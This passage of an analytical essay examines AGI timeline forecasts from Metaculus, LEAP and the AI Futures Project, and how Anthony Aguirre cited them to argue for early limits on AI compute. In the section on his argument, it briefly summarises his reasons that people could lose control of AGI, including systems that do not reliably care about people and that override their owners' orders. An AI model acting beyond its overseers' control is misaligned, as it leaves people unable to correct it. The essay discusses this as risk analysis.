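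The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Its members moved their dates later, then earlier again in April 2026 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave specific reasons, including new measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Metaculus's community prediction comes without such reasons, so an outsider cannot check whether a given revision was in proportion to the news.

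### How other groups compare

Other groups have forecast similar milestones, and some of their dates differ from Metaculus's by decades. The table includes each group's definition because the definitions differ too.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions in many fields, programs well and learns *Montezuma's Revenge* | Median 2060 |
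| Tournament experts | October 2022 | The same | Median 2046 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | The full question's tests, including the model car | Median 2040 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job, at limited cost | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus | About June 2026 | The full question's tests | Median February 2033 |
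| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | November–December 2026 | The full question's tests | Median April 2030 |

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best comparison because its criteria were very close to those of the full question. The main difference was that the video game replaced the model car, the only physical task, which should have made the test easier to pass. Yet Hadshar reports a median of 2060 from the superforecasters, 20 years later than the Metaculus forecast on the same day. The experts' median was 2046. Both groups were small, with 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts, and their ranges were very wide. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120.

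The tournament also gives a reason to check how a question defines AGI. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world to a comparable degree. Those who had answered the main question had put even odds on a system passing its tests by 2060. More people answered the survey, and they had less incentive to be careful, but the gap suggests that many forecasters thought passing such tests fell far short of being able to do everyone's job.

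The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, uses a standard closer to the second of these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's definition of AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

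LEAP's dates of 2050 and 2047 are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panelist considered 80% likely. An overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5%. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and linear interpolation between these puts 62.5% at about 2057. Metaculus's median at the time was 2033.

LEAP's harder definition explains some of that gap, but not why the AI Futures Project's dates are so much earlier than LEAP's. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as LEAP's, which requires an AI to beat strong professionals. They wrote half a year later and had METR's report, but half a year's news seems unlikely to have moved most of LEAP's panel by decades. The two groups disagree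 about how AI progress works, particularly about how much AI will speed up its own development.

Recent events favour the groups with earlier dates, at least on near-term progress. LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. METR put one model at just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute itself points out. The panel's underestimate of progress on coding tasks weakens the case for preferring its dates to those of Metaculus, though its forecast about every desk job in 2050 could still be right.

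*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August revision, states that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus users have to forecast what will actually happen, so their dates should also allow for a war, a chip shortage or a decision by governments to slow AI down.

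## How Aguirre used the forecasts to argue for urgency

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), the first version of his essay, Aguirre put the Metaculus forecasts in a footnote. By March 2025 he had renamed the essay *Keep the Future Human* and moved the forecasts to the executive summary, as part of the main evidence that AGI might be close. He also changed which part of the forecasts he reported.

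| Version | Where the forecasts appear | What Aguirre reports |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Footnote to a prediction that AI will keep improving until it matches human experts | Middle 50% ranges of 2025–2031 (weak) and 2026–2039 (full); 80% for parity by 2040 |
| February 2024 | Footnote to "We don't know" | 2025–2031 (weak) and 2026–2038 (full); 80% for parity |
| September 2024 | Footnote | The same ranges; 83% for parity |
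| March 2025 | Executive summary | 25% within 1–2 years, 50% within 2–5 years |

Aguirre wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how far away expert-level and superhuman systems were. In February 2024 he added the forecasts to that statement, which gave readers some idea of how wide the uncertainty was. For the full question, the middle half of the forecast ranged from about two to 14 years away, with a 25% chance of a longer wait.

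Aguirre could have chosen more alarming figures than these early ones. His 83% for the parity question matches the mean forecast at the time, and the median was much higher. His range for the weak question, which ended in 2031, may also have been out of date and more cautious than the forecast at the time. A copy of the question's page from December 2024 or earlier shows a range ending in May 2029.

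### Where the 2025 figures come from

In the 2025 summary, Aguirre attributed the forecasts to "expert predictors with proven track-records". The figures of one to two years and two to five years are better explained as the gap between Metaculus's weak and full questions than as ranges of uncertainty or the spread among several forecasters.

The next table measures the waits from early March 2025. The weak column has two figures because the nearest copies of that page, from December 2024 and mid-2025, fall before and after the essay. The full column uses the February 2025 copy of Metaculus.

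| Chance that it has happened | Weak question | Full question | Aguirre's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 to 10 months | 1.6 years | 1–2 years |
| 50% | 1.6 to 2.2 years | 5.1 years | 2–5 years |
| 75% | 4.2 to 5.2 years | 13.1 years | – |

The near end of each of Aguirre's ranges fits the forecast for the weak question, and the far end fits the forecast for the full one. Where he rounded noticeably, he did so cautiously, turning six to ten months into a year.

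The summary leaves out the bottom row. A careful reader can infer from a 50% chance within five years that there is a 50% chance of a longer wait, but not how much longer. Forecasters on the full question gave a 25% chance that it would take more than 13 years. If Aguirre had kept the format of his old footnote, the full range would have been 2026 to 2038, the same as in 2024. The forecast for full general AI had barely changed, so the 2025 summary was more urgent mostly because of how he presented it.

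Aguirre's figures were also soon out of date. By autumn 2025 the Metaculus forecasts had moved later, so the upper ends of his two ranges would have been about three and eight years instead of two and five.

### Who the "expert predictors" are

Anyone can open a Metaculus account and forecast. Another article cited Metaculus to support the claim that experts expect human-level AI within the reader's lifetime. In *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected to the word "experts". The article's authors conceded the point and offered to add a footnote explaining that most Metaculus forecasters are not experts in the field, but that their record compares well with that of many AI experts. The critic thought a footnote was not enough, because the main text would still mislead readers who had never heard of Metaculus.

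Aguirre's wording is easier to defend, because an "expert predictor" could be someone skilled at predicting, whatever they know about AI. Metaculus has such people, but its community prediction isn't limited to them, and it weights forecasts by recency, not by who made them. By the time of Aguirre's summary, Metaculus had already retired the version that favoured users with good records. The dates he seems to have used came from everyone who had forecast.

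*FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* announced a 2022 competition, run by Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, for stories set in a hopeful 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. Some readers found this implausible because they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a couple of years of AGI. Aguirre replied that Metaculus gave roughly a 20% chance that the gap would exceed five years. One reader dismissed the forecast, arguing that only fools would tie up their money in a bet on something so distant.

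Aguirre said that Metaculus users do not stake anything. He conceded that the site's incentives could still skew forecasts, but called it "a pretty good aggregator" of what people who think about such issues believe. He added that many users belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and that most of the top forecasters knew the arguments about AI. This defence is sensible, but it concerned the gap between AGI and superintelligence, not the date of AGI. It also makes the forecasts harder to treat as outside confirmation, because effective altruists have worried about AI for years and the forecasters had probably read many of the same arguments as Aguirre.

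Aguirre, writing on the forum as aaguirre, warned that people can get an excellent Brier score by choosing easy questions. Someone who answers 100 questions that seem almost certain, puts 99% on the likelier answer each time and is wrong three times would have an excellent average score of about 0.03, but would have shown little ability to predict anything difficult. Aguirre thought a high place on the site's points table was better evidence of skill, because points reward both accuracy and experience. Even a high place is only indirect evidence that someone can predict when AGI will arrive.

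### Which AGI the forecasts describe

Aguirre sets a very high threshold for "full AGI", which he defines as a system that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or beyond expert level, and can learn efficiently. He asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one tireless worker who costs less than the minimum wage. Such a system could run a company or do original research.

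Neither Metaculus question requires anything close to this, since their tasks are mostly short. The full question is stricter than Aguirre's definition only in requiring the system to assemble a model car, because his definition doesn't cover physical work.

Aguirre hedges in the summary by referring to AGI "by some definition". This makes the sentence defensible, since the tests in each Metaculus question amount to a definition. But the rest of his argument is about systems that outperform the best human experts, and he cites no forecast of when those will arrive. The shorter waits are the least relevant because they come from the weak question. In early 2025 he already considered OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a partial example of the level just below full AGI, provided it had suitable tools and worked on mathematics, programming or some hard sciences.

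The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. The forum critic who objected to "experts" also cited a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound similar.

### The argument for starting now

Aguirre's argument begins with the possibility that AGI is only years away. He then argues that people would not be able to control it, and gives several reasons:

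- Developers do not know how to make an advanced system reliably care about what people want.
- A system that did care about people would have to refuse some harmful orders, so its owners would not be fully in control.
- Companies and armies would hand decisions to an obedient system because it was faster and better than they were, and might be unable to take them back.
- Rival governments would see such a system as a threat to their existence and might try to steal or destroy it.

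Aguirre wants governments to start limiting computation now because laws, treaties and ways to monitor computer chips take time to create, and a system is very hard to withdraw once it has spread. In 2023 he proposed a hard limit near the amount used to train GPT-4, which he put at about 10^25 operations. He wrote that the largest training runs had grown 100 million times in ten years. If that trend continued, delaying the limit by a year would let the largest run grow about sixfold. This reason for acting early does not depend on any particular date for AGI.

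Aguirre also argues that expert-level AI is "very likely a short step" from superintelligence. The Metaculus forecasts only partly support this. In 2025 Metaculus users put the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence at 36 months, but gave a 25% chance that it would exceed 164 months, or nearly 14 years. Weak AGI is well below expert level, so Aguirre could reasonably expect a shorter gap from expert-level AI. Still, the forecasters were much less certain than he was that the gap would be short.

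Aguirre gives four other grounds for thinking that AGI could come soon:

- **Scaling.** AI has improved reliably as developers have used more computation, and Aguirre expects this to continue.
- **Company leaders' beliefs.** People who run AI companies think AGI is close. In 2023 he noted that OpenAI had said superintelligence could arrive that decade.
- **Work on autonomy.** Companies are trying to turn assistants into agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves.
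- **AI improving AI.** AI already helps to write code, design chips and produce training data, which could speed up later progress.

Aguirre argues the point about scaling in the most detail. In the 2025 version, he lists capabilities that AI still lacks and estimates how each will reach human level. For planning, he gives a 10% chance that this will happen through scaling alone, 85% through scaling combined with known techniques, and 5% through new techniques. He concludes from such estimates that AI is "quite on-track" for broadly above-human intelligence without new techniques.

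Aguirre's own estimates support less confidence than "on-track" implies. Leaving aside sentience, he gives thirteen of the capabilities in his table a 5 to 30% chance each of needing new techniques. If the thirteen were independent, there would be only about a 16% chance that none needed them. Aguirre points out that they are not independent, so the true figure should be higher. But it can't exceed 70%, because he gives one capability, an up-to-date model of the world, a 30% chance of needing new techniques. This doesn't make AGI distant, since researchers might find those techniques quickly and AI could be dangerous without all thirteen capabilities.

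The other grounds vary in strength. Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they also need to attract investors, and Aguirre warns readers to remember this when judging companies' claims. Evidence that AI helps to develop AI is more direct, though in early 2025 he still described fully autonomous self-improvement as "not yet possible".

The Metaculus forecasts are only partly independent of these four grounds. Metaculus users can see the same scaling trends, hear the same company leaders and read about the same agents, and their forecasts presumably reflect all of this. The forecasts are useful mainly because they turn that evidence into a probability, which Aguirre's other grounds do not.

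### Whether a 25% chance is enough

A person can accept Aguirre's argument without thinking that AGI will probably come soon. If there is a 25% chance of AGI within a few years, and a 50% chance that AGI without adequate controls would lead to a permanent loss of control, the combined risk is 12.5%. Few people would board an aircraft with even a much smaller chance of crashing. The 50% figure is only an illustration, but the combined risk depends as much on how dangerous AGI is as on when it arrives.

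Whether governments should start at once depends on how much they would lose by waiting. Suppose effective controls take three years to build. The table shows the chance that AGI arrives before the controls are ready, based on forecasts for the full question and assuming that the probability builds up evenly between the known dates.

| Date of forecast | Start now | Start in two years | Added risk from waiting |
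|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 7% | 12% | 5 points |
| March 2025 | 35% | 49% | 14 points |
| October 2025 | 25% | 36% | 11 points |

Between March and October 2025 the median date moved three years later, but the amount a two-year delay would have added fell only from 14 to 11 percentage points. Someone who found the argument convincing in March had little reason to abandon it in October. Using the April 2022 forecast, which had a much later median date, makes a bigger difference, but a two-year delay would still have added five points.

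However, a 25% chance of AGI in the near future supports quick steps, such as an emergency limit on the largest training runs, much better than it supports slow ones. For example, a forecast might give a 25% chance of AGI in the next three years and another 25% spread over the following 30, which puts the median 33 years away. Controls that take three years to build would come too late for the early danger even if work began now, so waiting two years adds less than two percentage points of risk. For a measure that takes only one year, the same delay adds about 17 points. If a limit on computation needs a treaty that takes a decade to negotiate, the later part of the forecast, which Aguirre left out in 2025, becomes important.

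Limits also have drawbacks if AGI turns out to be far away. Aguirre thinks these are modest because less powerful AI could provide nearly all the benefits people want, and governments could lift the limits later, but nobody could reverse a loss of control. He concedes that some benefits, possibly including cures for diseases, would probably come more slowly. A delay of 13 years may also do irreversible harm to people who are ill now.

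### What Aguirre thinks forecasts are for

In an AXRP interview released in February 2025, Filan asked Aguirre how useful Metaculus had been to the Future of Life Institute, and Aguirre answered, "Surprisingly little". He said it hardly ever matters whether an event is 70 or 80% likely, because people would make the same decision either way. He had found it more valuable to work out exactly what to ask and to keep track of who predicts well.

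Aguirre thought large differences in probability mattered, such as the difference between a 1% and a 10% chance. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Metaculus gave a higher chance of war than most people did, and he believed that a few people had left Ukraine because of the forecast. He also thought that whether the AGI forecast was 2030 or 2035 made "quite a big difference" to work on AI safety. He said people in the field took the forecast seriously because Metaculus had a track record and its users were knowledgeable and careful.

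By that standard, the forecast's move later in 2025 from April 2030 to June 2033 should have mattered. A five-year research project that would finish just in time under the earlier date could have years to spare under the later one. But in the same interview he gave reasons for pausing AGI development that would apply under either forecast: companies were racing to build it with little oversight, and nobody had an adequate system for managing the risks.

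He had taken a similar position on the open letter that his institute published in March 2023. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not give a date for AGI, although forecast dates were quickly getting closer and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* appeared the same week. In a later forum comment, aaguirre wrote that the call for a pause was a response to an out-of-control race to build larger systems without reasonable assurances of safety, and did not depend on any particular capability or risk.

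Aguirre returned to timing when promoting the 2025 essay, but without the percentages. The description of the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, a podcast episode about the essay, describes companies succeeding at AGI "soon, possibly within years". In the forum comment, his condition for ending a pause was that developers first show an outside body that it was safe to continue, which did not depend on a forecast.
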